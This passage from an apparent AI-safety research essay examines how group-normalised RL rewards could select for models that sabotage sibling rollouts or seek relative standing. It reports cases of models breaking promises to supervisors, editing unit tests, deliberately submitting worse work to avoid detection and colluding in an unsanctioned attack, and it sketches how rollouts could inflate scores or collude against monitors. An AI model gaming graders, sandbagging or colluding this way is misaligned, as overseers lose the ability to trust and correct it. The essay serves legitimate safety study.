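*Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (2026) also derives this factor, for a reward that includes each generated video's average distance from its siblings. With a group-mean baseline, this distance term keeps only $(G-2)/(G-1)$ of its intended weight, which is zero in a group of two and two thirds in a group of four. For bonuses of this kind, Gao and colleagues put the remaining weight at half that, because they also count the benefit to the other member of each pair as part of the goal.

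Gao and colleagues also saw the effect in a trained model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Each prompt gave a survey question and a country, and the model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from that country. The reward was twice the share of the population that gave that answer, minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer. The average reward is highest when the policy's answers match the country's split of opinion.

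With two outputs per question, both get the same penalty for matching each other, so centring cancels it. Only the reward for popular answers remains, and the theory predicts that the policy will always give the majority answer. After 200 steps of GRPO, the policy came close to this. On unseen questions, its squared distance from the human distribution rose from 0.20 in the untrained model to 0.49. The average score under this reward is a constant minus that distance, so training lowered the average score it was meant to raise. Training without a baseline brought the distance to 0.13, and an estimator that correctly weighted each output's effect on the rewards of the others in its group brought it to 0.08.

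In that experiment, the reward's designers built in the dependence between rollouts, and the policy lost a bonus without learning any sabotage. The result shows that the term for effects on groupmates operates in real training, but it doesn't show how often a policy would discover a harmful action by itself.

The corrected estimator, which Gao and colleagues call Team-GRPO, credits each output with the change it makes to the group's mean score, multiplied by the group size. For the four actions in the table, this credit equals the change in the group's total score, so the estimator would strongly discourage sabotage. It would also give an output four times as much credit for raising all four scores as for raising only its own by the same amount, which is a drawback if the output raises them by tampering with a grader.

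It also needs the scores that the other outputs in the group would have received without the output in question. A program can compute these scores when the reward is a formula over a group of texts. But if one rollout has deleted a file, the only way to get these scores is to run the other three again.

### The case that the two aims cannot separate

In ordinary chat training, a reward model with fixed weights scores each output alone, and the policy writes each output without access to the others, so a rollout cannot affect its siblings' scores. In a group of four, the mean includes the rollout's own score, so raising its expected raw score raises its expected advantage by three quarters as much. A model seeking a high raw score and one seeking a high standing in its group would therefore write the same outputs, receive the same updates and end with equally high scores. Such training could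 not favour one aim over the other. Which aim a model acquired, if either, would depend on something else, such as which was easier for the network to represent.

This argument holds exactly for centring but only approximately for scaling, even for isolated rollouts. Suppose the siblings score 2, 3 and 6, and the policy can write either a safe answer that scores 5 or a risky one that scores 0 or 12 with equal probability.

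| Choice | Expected raw score | Expected centred score | Expected whitened score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Gamble | 6 | 1.75 | 0.17 |

A raw-score seeker takes the gamble, and so does a standing seeker if the program only centres the scores. If the program whitens them, the standing seeker should play safe, because the score of 12 also raises the standard deviation it is divided by, so its whitened value is only 1.60. Mallen describes a similar effect from clipping in PPO. Once an action's probability has moved by about 20% in one round, a higher return brings no further reinforcement, so training might favour a model that cares less and less about each additional point.

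Outside this setting, the aims can differ more. Agents that run code may share machines, files or services with other rollouts. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists races between agents on shared paths, counters and graders among the defects in its training environments, and locks for each instance among the fixes. Some of those races may be between agents that work on one rollout together and share its reward, so those agents are not rivals. *Avalon-M1* also reports that many kinds of defect were first found in rollouts rather than code review, which suggests that policies find openings their developers missed. In the search task described earlier, a rewritten query's score depended on which rewritten documents it competed with, so the rollouts affected one another without sharing any files.

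Sharing an environment does not by itself break the proof. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) studies groups in which every rollout faces the same random draw of the environment, such as which tool calls fail and whether the grader reverses its verdict. The rollouts can't change one another's scores, and for any given draw they are independent. The proof therefore holds for each draw, and so for the average over draws, which means the two aims coincide here too.

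In some recipes, the raw score already measures an answer's standing among its rivals. If a judge compares four answers and scores each by its share of wins, the four scores always add up to the same total, so no change in the policy can raise the average. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO still uses these scores, giving them slightly more than their full weight. A raw-score seeker and a standing seeker again have the same aim, but here both would gain from an answer that persuaded the judge its rivals were wrong.

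Mallen suggests that a value network could also lead training to select for antagonism, towards rollouts on merely similar prompts. The effect is less direct than in a group. The value function's predictions come from earlier training, so harming other rollouts in the same round doesn't change the prediction subtracted from the saboteur's own score. The harm lowers later predictions, which gives every later output to those prompts a larger advantage, including outputs that harmed no one. An increase that is the same for all outputs to a prompt averages out.

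Training could still reinforce harm through the value function if the harm fell mainly on rollouts that behave differently. Suppose half the rollouts follow some convention when they write to a shared folder, and the other half can't understand what is written there. If the followers score 5 and the others 1, the value function learns to predict 3, so the followers get an advantage of +2 and the others −2. Programs that also whiten the advantages subtract the batch mean. Harm to other rollouts lowers that mean within the same round, but harm to one rollout barely changes the mean of a thousand.

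### Selection without wanting

The argument so far has inferred what a model might want from what training reinforces. Turner rejects that inference for algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. He argues that training doesn't produce such an agent by default, because a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and early in training those computations are about the task. For example, if a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so those computations grow stronger.

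Turner answers the argument that training selects for high reward by saying that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with high reward. For example, if the goal is always the only red object in a maze, selecting for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes but didn't produce animals whose main aim is to spread them.

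His point applies especially to isolated rollouts, where a good answer, a high raw score and a high standing always occur together. Training therefore strengthens all three possible aims equally, but "write a good answer" has an advantage because the network was already computing it.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) makes a related argument about what a policy can observe, which is that the model never receives a reward because the program scores its outputs only after the model has written them. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit.

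One of Ringer's examples is CoinRun, a video game in which experimenters trained an agent with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Training had selected for both reaching the coin and running right, and the agent learned to run right.

Training can spread a harmful habit that has no aim behind it. Suppose a policy sometimes clears a shared temporary folder when it finishes, and its siblings lose work they had stored there. Their scores fall, its advantage rises, and the update makes the clearing more common. This looks like the behavior of a model that seeks relative standing, but the model may not represent its siblings at all. Finding such a habit in a trained model would therefore confirm the algebra, but it would not show that the model had a motive.

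Paul Christiano gave the best reply to Turner in a comment on the essay. He argued that a system that understands its situation well and chooses the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform one that simply tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this argument is strongest when reward differs slightly but constantly from every other plausible target, because a model that reasons about what the scorer will reward then always has a small edge.

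Raw score and standing meet that condition only where rollouts interact often. Where they rarely interact, a standing seeker has little advantage over a raw-score seeker. But that advantage is also Turner's reason for doubt, because training can only reinforce what the policy tries, and a policy that never touches its siblings' files is never reinforced for doing so.

Language models also weaken Turner's argument through pretraining, whose effects his essay leaves open. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about rewards, scores and reinforcement learning, so a model can have thoughts about earning a high score before any reinforcement begins. If those thoughts tend to come before good outputs, training can strengthen them. Mallen also points out that a fitness-seeker need not reason explicitly about reward each time, because it can store most of that reasoning as habits and only has to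 behave as though it wanted the signal.

### What a policy could know about its batch

A standing seeker seems to need information that a raw-score seeker doesn't. A model can often estimate its own raw score, for example by running the tests that come with a coding problem, but it can't look up its siblings' scores.

A model may not need to see the sibling samples to estimate the group mean. They come from the same policy on the same prompt, so a model that knows how well it usually does on such prompts already has a fair estimate. With batch centring, the mean also covers other prompts, which the model can't see, so its best guess is its average reward over all its training. The documentation for common training libraries is public, so a model may also have learned from pretraining that training programs subtract these means.

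None of this knowledge would change what an isolated standing seeker does under centring, because the seeker can't change the mean. Its behaviour would differ only if it could influence the other rollouts and had some idea how its actions affected them.

A standing seeker's siblings are copies of it. If it assumes that the other three will make the same choice it does, no action gains anything, because four identical choices leave every advantage at 0. Sabotage looks attractive only to an agent that treats its siblings' choices as fixed. Training favours this reasoning because the update compares the rollouts that took an action with those that didn't. Mallen similarly writes that reinforcement learning in theory selects for agents that consider only the effects their own action causes.

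After training, there is no comparison group. A user asks a question and gets one answer, and no program computes a mean. Mallen thinks it is unclear what even an ordinary reward-seeker would do in deployment, but suggests it might act as though it were still in training. To do the same, a standing-seeker would have to imagine both the score and the rivals.

### Would standing seekers collude?

Safety researchers worry that copies of a model might collude against their developers, for instance when one copy monitors another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers are less prone to this than schemers, because one copy has no stake in another's reward and would report the other copy to earn its own. Mallen suggests that zero-sum seekers might collude even less.

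Advantages within a group always add up to zero, so no deal can make every standing seeker in the group better off. Ordinary reward-seekers could all gain by seizing the scoring system together and giving everyone the maximum reward. That deal is worth nothing to standing seekers, because their advantages would all be 0.

The same feature would make standing seekers harder to appease. Redwood Research proposes that developers could satisfy many fitness-seekers with few resources by giving them what they want as long as they behave safely. Giving high scores to a whole group of standing seekers would satisfy none of them.

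This protection is limited, because three members of a group can still gain at the expense of the fourth. If they lower its score by 4, each of them gains 1 and the victim loses 3. Rollouts in different groups are not rivals under group centring, so nothing in their aims would stop them from helping one another. This would normally apply to a monitor checking another copy's work, since the two would be answering different prompts. A whole group could also gain by adding fake rollouts. If the four scores are 2, 3, 5 and 6, adding four dummy entries at −10 lowers the mean from 4 to −3 and gives the real rollouts advantages of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

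Mallen is not much reassured by arguments that collusion is hard. He notes that once some copies controlled the reward system, they could reward the others in return with almost no sacrifice, so even a slight regard for them would be enough. This would be harder for standing seekers, because one member of the group can gain only if another loses, but it may be easy to supply a real or fake loser.

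### Tournaments

Workers paid by rank are in a similar position. In 1981 the economists Lazear and Rosen analysed contracts that give a fixed prize to whoever produces most, however narrow the margin. Gao and colleagues cite their work, and a 1989 article by Lazear, for the point that such contracts can reward workers for harming a rival. The contracts also share the main attraction of centring. If a bad season cuts every salesperson's results by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, just as an offset leaves the advantages the same.

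Whitening is most like a contest with fixed prizes when each group has two rollouts, because only the sign of the difference between their rewards then counts. Centring without rescaling is more like a bonus that grows with the margin of victory, so a rollout can gain by lowering the score of a sibling it has already beaten.

The comparison fails because rollouts are not competitors in the way workers are. Workers know the rules before they start, weigh the prize against the effort, and can see whom they would have to hinder. A rollout makes no such decision unless the policy already has an aim, and whether it has one is the question at issue. The rollouts in a training group are also samples from a single policy, and the winner keeps no prize. The update reinforces the winning behaviour in the policy that produces all later rollouts, so successful sabotage makes those rollouts more likely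 to sabotage each other. A firm whose workers sabotage each other still employs some who don't, whereas in the earlier example all four rollouts ended up sabotaging, scoring −7.

Biology may offer a better model, because selection works in a population without anyone wanting anything. Gao and colleagues point to work by Hamilton in 1970 and Schaffer in 1988 on spite, meaning behaviour that harms others without benefiting the one who does it. In a population of fixed size, selection depends on how an individual does compared with the average of the others, and centring computes this quantity within a group. Harming one rival helps less as the population grows. Lowering one other output's reward by 4 points raises an output's advantage by 1 in a group of four, but by only 0.06 in a group of 64.

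Gao and colleagues find that as groups grow, GRPO's weight on harm to others shrinks towards zero. Larger groups therefore weaken the incentive for an action that hurts one sibling or does a fixed total amount of damage. They don't weaken it for an action that hurts every sibling at once, such as corrupting a grader that the whole group shares. In a group of 64, if each of the other 63 loses 4 points, the saboteur's advantage rises by 3.94, compared with 3 in a group of four.

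## What behavioural tests on trained models can show

Selection arguments suggest which aims training might produce, but only tests can show what a particular trained model responds to. Such tests are hard to design because a model that writes good code for its users and one that writes good code for its grader produce the same code as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell these apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed what models believe their grader rewards in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. For them, the grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model after release.

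### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one such evaluation, the user asked for a random odd number while stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4. But capable models often recognize such a conflict as a test. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a grader and a user with different tastes in code, it reasoned that this was a test and wrote the code the user preferred. This doesn't show whether it cared about the user or had guessed that the real graders would reward siding with the user.

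Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief through further training, using a method called synthetic document finetuning. For each claim, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers, all written as though the claim were true, and finetuned the model on them. The documents describe what someone prefers but never show an AI system acting on the preference, because the model could copy such examples.

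The claims were about three Python style choices with no right answer: building lists with comprehensions or for-loops, using single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or failing immediately.

An early version of the method instilled one preference at a time and failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it read about an invented EU law in favour of comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and it wrote comprehensions. The remedy was to give the grader and another authority opposite preferences, and to train a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, define the result as

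$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $R$ is the share of outputs with style $f$, $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority prefers the opposite. The other authority is the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, the invented EU law. The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, 0 for one that ignores both authorities, and −100 for one that always follows the other authority.

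Differences between rates are compressed near 0% and 100%, so the paper mostly reports the gap as a difference in log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, which are unbounded.

### A gap that widened during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three styles, six pairings of authorities and two directions, and then examined the code the copies wrote in 14 evaluations.

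On average, the grader's lead over each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one (estimated probability 1.000 in each case). The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the researchers attribute the growth to the grader in particular. One of those gaps did grow, though, as the users' lead over EU law increased with an estimated probability of 0.98. On coding tasks built around an ethical dilemma, however, the grader's lead over users probably shrank, as the estimated probability that it had grown was only 0.17.

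Later checkpoints recalled the invented documents somewhat more readily, which might explain why the grader gap grew. In ten of the evaluations, about 11% of the late checkpoint's outputs with the longest reasoning mentioned the instilled preferences, compared with about 1% of the early checkpoint's. The researchers repeated the analysis using only outputs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the probability that the average grader gap still grew was at least 0.997. This control rests on few outputs, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples in each of those ten evaluations.

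The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. One copy of the model read about a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty. The other read about a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that demands completing the task at any cost. In the evaluation Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a certain file-editing tool to finish its task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

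| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any invented documents. Nearly all of its change therefore came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that it had been acting as though completion was what counted. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient regardless of who wanted it. The gap between copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The gap also widened on Log Falsification, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

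These results come from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The lack of safety training may have made the late checkpoint more responsive to the grader, but it can't be the whole explanation. The released version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that had safety training, also leaned towards the grader.

### Checking the measure on models with known aims

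To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the intended authority. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over the user by 81 points on comprehensions. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which had to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. Even so, the gap doesn't always match the preference that training was meant to produce.

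A harder check used two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5, had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On comprehensions in short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the cheating gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than editing tests. Before seeing these numbers, Redwood's staff had also judged that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

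When the researchers trained a smaller model five times in the same setting, with an earlier recipe and overlapping sets of documents, the final rates differed by up to 4 points. Fully independent runs would differ more. The 53-point rise for gpt-oss-120b is far larger than these differences, but the 13-point rise for Kimi K2.5 could more easily be noise.

### Why a large gap fits both agents

If an output can change only its own score, raising its raw score also raises its standing. So a raw-score seeker and a standing seeker that both believe the grader rewards list comprehensions will write them, and both will switch to for-loops when that belief changes. Both would have a grader gap of 100 points.

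The same holds for the honesty evaluations, where breaking the promise raises only the model's own score. A model that wanted to influence deployment, another of the fitness-seekers described earlier, might also behave this way if it thought the grader decided which behaviour survives. The gap measures how strongly behaviour follows the grader rather than a rival authority, but not which quantity the model wants from the grader, because the same action raises all of them in every task.

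Højmark and colleagues designed the measure for a different question, and they say it also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

### Grader awareness in system cards

Recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, report how often the model seems to be aware of its grader during training. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

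Figures for later models are higher in some settings. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, summarizes the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and reports a figure of about 24% for training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was easy, with 6% actively exploitative. The 5% and 24% figures don't show growth from one model to the next, because the 5% covers a broad sample of episodes and the 24% covers only high-risk coding environments.

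A model can be aware of grading without seeking reward, just as a student may know that an essay will get a mark and still write what she thinks is true. Most of the awareness that Anthropic found in these later models looked like a passive belief that grading would follow. To check whether the belief affected behaviour, its researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader while the model worked. Rewarded habits became less common and the training reward fell, so the representation did have an effect, but mostly on habits of style and presentation.

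A model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In evaluations that Højmark and colleagues designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39 to 42%, so models can target the grader without mentioning it.

The same paper cites a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This case doesn't distinguish a raw-score seeker from a standing seeker, because both would have reason to hold back if they expected a check to cancel the score. A raw-score seeker that didn't expect this would have submitted the perfect solution.

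### Experiments on relative payoffs

Psychologists have a test that seems closer to the contrast between absolute and relative payoffs. Suppose slot machine A pays 40 and is always paired with a machine that pays 20, while machine C pays 60 and is always paired with one that pays 80. After participants have practised on both pairs, the experimenter offers them A against C for the first time. C pays more, but A was the better machine in its pair. Someone who remembers payoffs relative to the pair, much like the values group whitening produces, values A at +1 and C at −1 and picks A.

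*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 on tasks of this kind, with a full record of past payoffs in the prompt. Both models were biased towards relatively better options, as people and animals are. Making the comparisons explicit in the prompt strengthened the bias, and asking the models to estimate expected payoffs removed it. In further work that year, the same researchers found preliminary signs of relative valuation in a model that had only been pretrained.

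These models are now several generations old, but the results still matter for interpreting a newer test. Since the bias can appear without any reinforcement learning, finding it in a trained model wouldn't show that normalized rewards caused it. The bias also concerns how a model values its own options, whereas a standing seeker compares its score with those of other outputs. A slot-machine task doesn't test whether a model would give up points to stay ahead of other outputs.

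Games with several players come closer. Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent language models mostly defected in four social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, defecting earns a player more and leaves the other with less, whatever the other does. A player who wants a high payoff and a player who wants to finish ahead both defect, so the result can't distinguish them.

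A setting where helping does not lower the helper's payoff is more useful. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety, found that some models still failed to help other agents, and that tiny incentives for sharing improved the models that cooperated little. Suppose help gives the recipient 10 points. A player who cares only about its own payoff is indifferent, while one who cares about relative standing should refuse. A bonus of 1 point for the helper gives the first player a reason to help, but the second should still refuse because it would fall 9 points behind the recipient.

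If the bonus was smaller than what the recipient gained, the improvement fits an interest in the model's own payoff better than an interest in its standing relative to the recipient. This evidence is weak because the payoffs were points in a game, not training scores, and the model may have responded to the bonus as a sign that the designers wanted it to share.

### Agents that gave up their own scores

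In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. They were supposed to work separately but had found one another through a message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported that some of these agents gave up their own evaluation scores to gain information useful to the others. Neither hypothetical agent, in its pure form, would have a reason to do this. Both the raw-score seeker and the standing seeker lose by giving up score, and the standing seeker also loses by helping its rivals.

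One proposed explanation is cooperative training, in which several agents all receive the team's reward. Suppose each of five agents gets one point for every correct answer in the team. If they work alone and each succeeds 20% of the time, each agent's expected reward is 1. If one agent explores instead of answering, and what it learns raises the others' success rate to 50%, each agent's expected reward is 2, including the explorer's. Training would reinforce this behaviour, which might carry over to settings where each agent has its own score.

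The effect of training also depends on how the program centres rewards. If it centred them across many teams, a team with a sacrificing member would get a higher advantage than one without. If it instead scored the five members separately and centred those scores, the sacrificing agent's expected advantage would be −0.4, and training would discourage the sacrifice.

OpenAI has said that it trains agents to collaborate on shared tasks and believes some unsanctioned collaboration generalized from this training. That supports the explanation, but it remains a hypothesis inferred from an incident, not a result from a controlled training run.

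Alternatively, the agents may have learned to follow instructions they found in their environment, as they do when a coordinating agent assigns them part of a task, and so treated other agents' posts as orders. In that case, an agent's sacrifice should depend on how clearly another agent asks, whereas the first explanation predicts that it depends on how much the agent expects the group to gain. The incident also can't entirely rule out that the agents cared about their individual scores, because an agent that believed its score was already lost would give up nothing by helping.

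### How to adapt the test

The method of Højmark and colleagues could distinguish the two agents if the invented documents described how the grader compares scores as well as what it rewards. No such experiment appears to have been published. The experiment would need choices on which the agents disagree, and two offers to one output in a group of four are enough.

| Agent | Offer 1: 4 points for itself only, or 3 for itself and 10 for each sibling | Offer 2: 3 points for itself only, or 4 for itself and 10 for each sibling |
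|---|---|---|
| Raw-score seeker | Itself only | Everyone |
| Standing seeker | Itself only | Itself only |
| Agent that wants the highest total | Everyone | Everyone |

In the second offer, helping everyone raises the group's mean by 8.5 points, so the output's centred score falls by 4.5. A gain for that output alone raises its centred score by 2.25. A generous agent and a raw-score seeker make the same choice in the second offer, so the test includes the first offer to distinguish them.

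The choice should arise inside an ordinary task. For example, a model with one tool call left could either polish its own program or repair a test file that all four attempts share. The prompt would state how many points each action is worth but not how the scores enter training, so the model would have to rely on its own beliefs about that.

Instilling the belief would then show whether the model cares about the training update itself. One copy would read that the grader curves its scores, so that an output counts only by its distance from the average of the other answers to the same prompt, and that OpenAI's leadership judges each answer by itself. The other copy would read the reverse. Both copies would read equally often about competition, so its salience could not explain a difference between them. Let $R_{\text{self}}$ be the share of choices in the second offer that benefit only the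 model itself. Then

$$\text{curve gap} = R_{\text{self}}(\text{grader curves}) - R_{\text{self}}(\text{grader does not curve}).$$

A raw-score seeker helps everyone in both copies, while an agent that always wants to finish ahead helps only itself in both. Both have a curve gap of zero, but they differ in how often they help everyone. A large positive gap would point to a model that wants its behaviour reinforced and switches strategy when it thinks that only relative scores count. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar distinction between an AI that wants a grader to give it a high score, which developers could satisfy without changing its weights, and an AI that wants its behaviour reinforced through weight updates.

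Several controls would make the result easier to interpret. The experimenters could ask the model to give the same help to outputs that answer a different prompt. Under group centring those outputs aren't rivals, so a standing seeker has no reason to refuse, whereas a model that is simply unhelpful would refuse in both cases. They could also train one model to pursue raw scores and another to pursue standing, and check that the test identifies each, as Højmark and colleagues did with their three authorities. Running the test on checkpoints from before, during and after reinforcement learning would show whether the preference already existed after pretraining.

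The invented documents are the weakest part of the design. Højmark and colleagues warn that models may come to notice such training. They also report that their own models didn't always recall the documents in complex tasks, even when the models answered direct questions about them correctly. A rule about how scores are averaged is more abstract than a preference for for-loops, so models might recall or apply it less often.

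Developers could avoid giving models false beliefs by training one copy with curved scores and another with absolute ones, then telling each copy the truth about its own grading. Redwood Research mentions similar "honest tests" as a way to notice reward-seekers. This would cost more, and the two copies would differ in their training as well as their beliefs, so the experimenters would also need copies trained in the same two ways but not told how they were graded.
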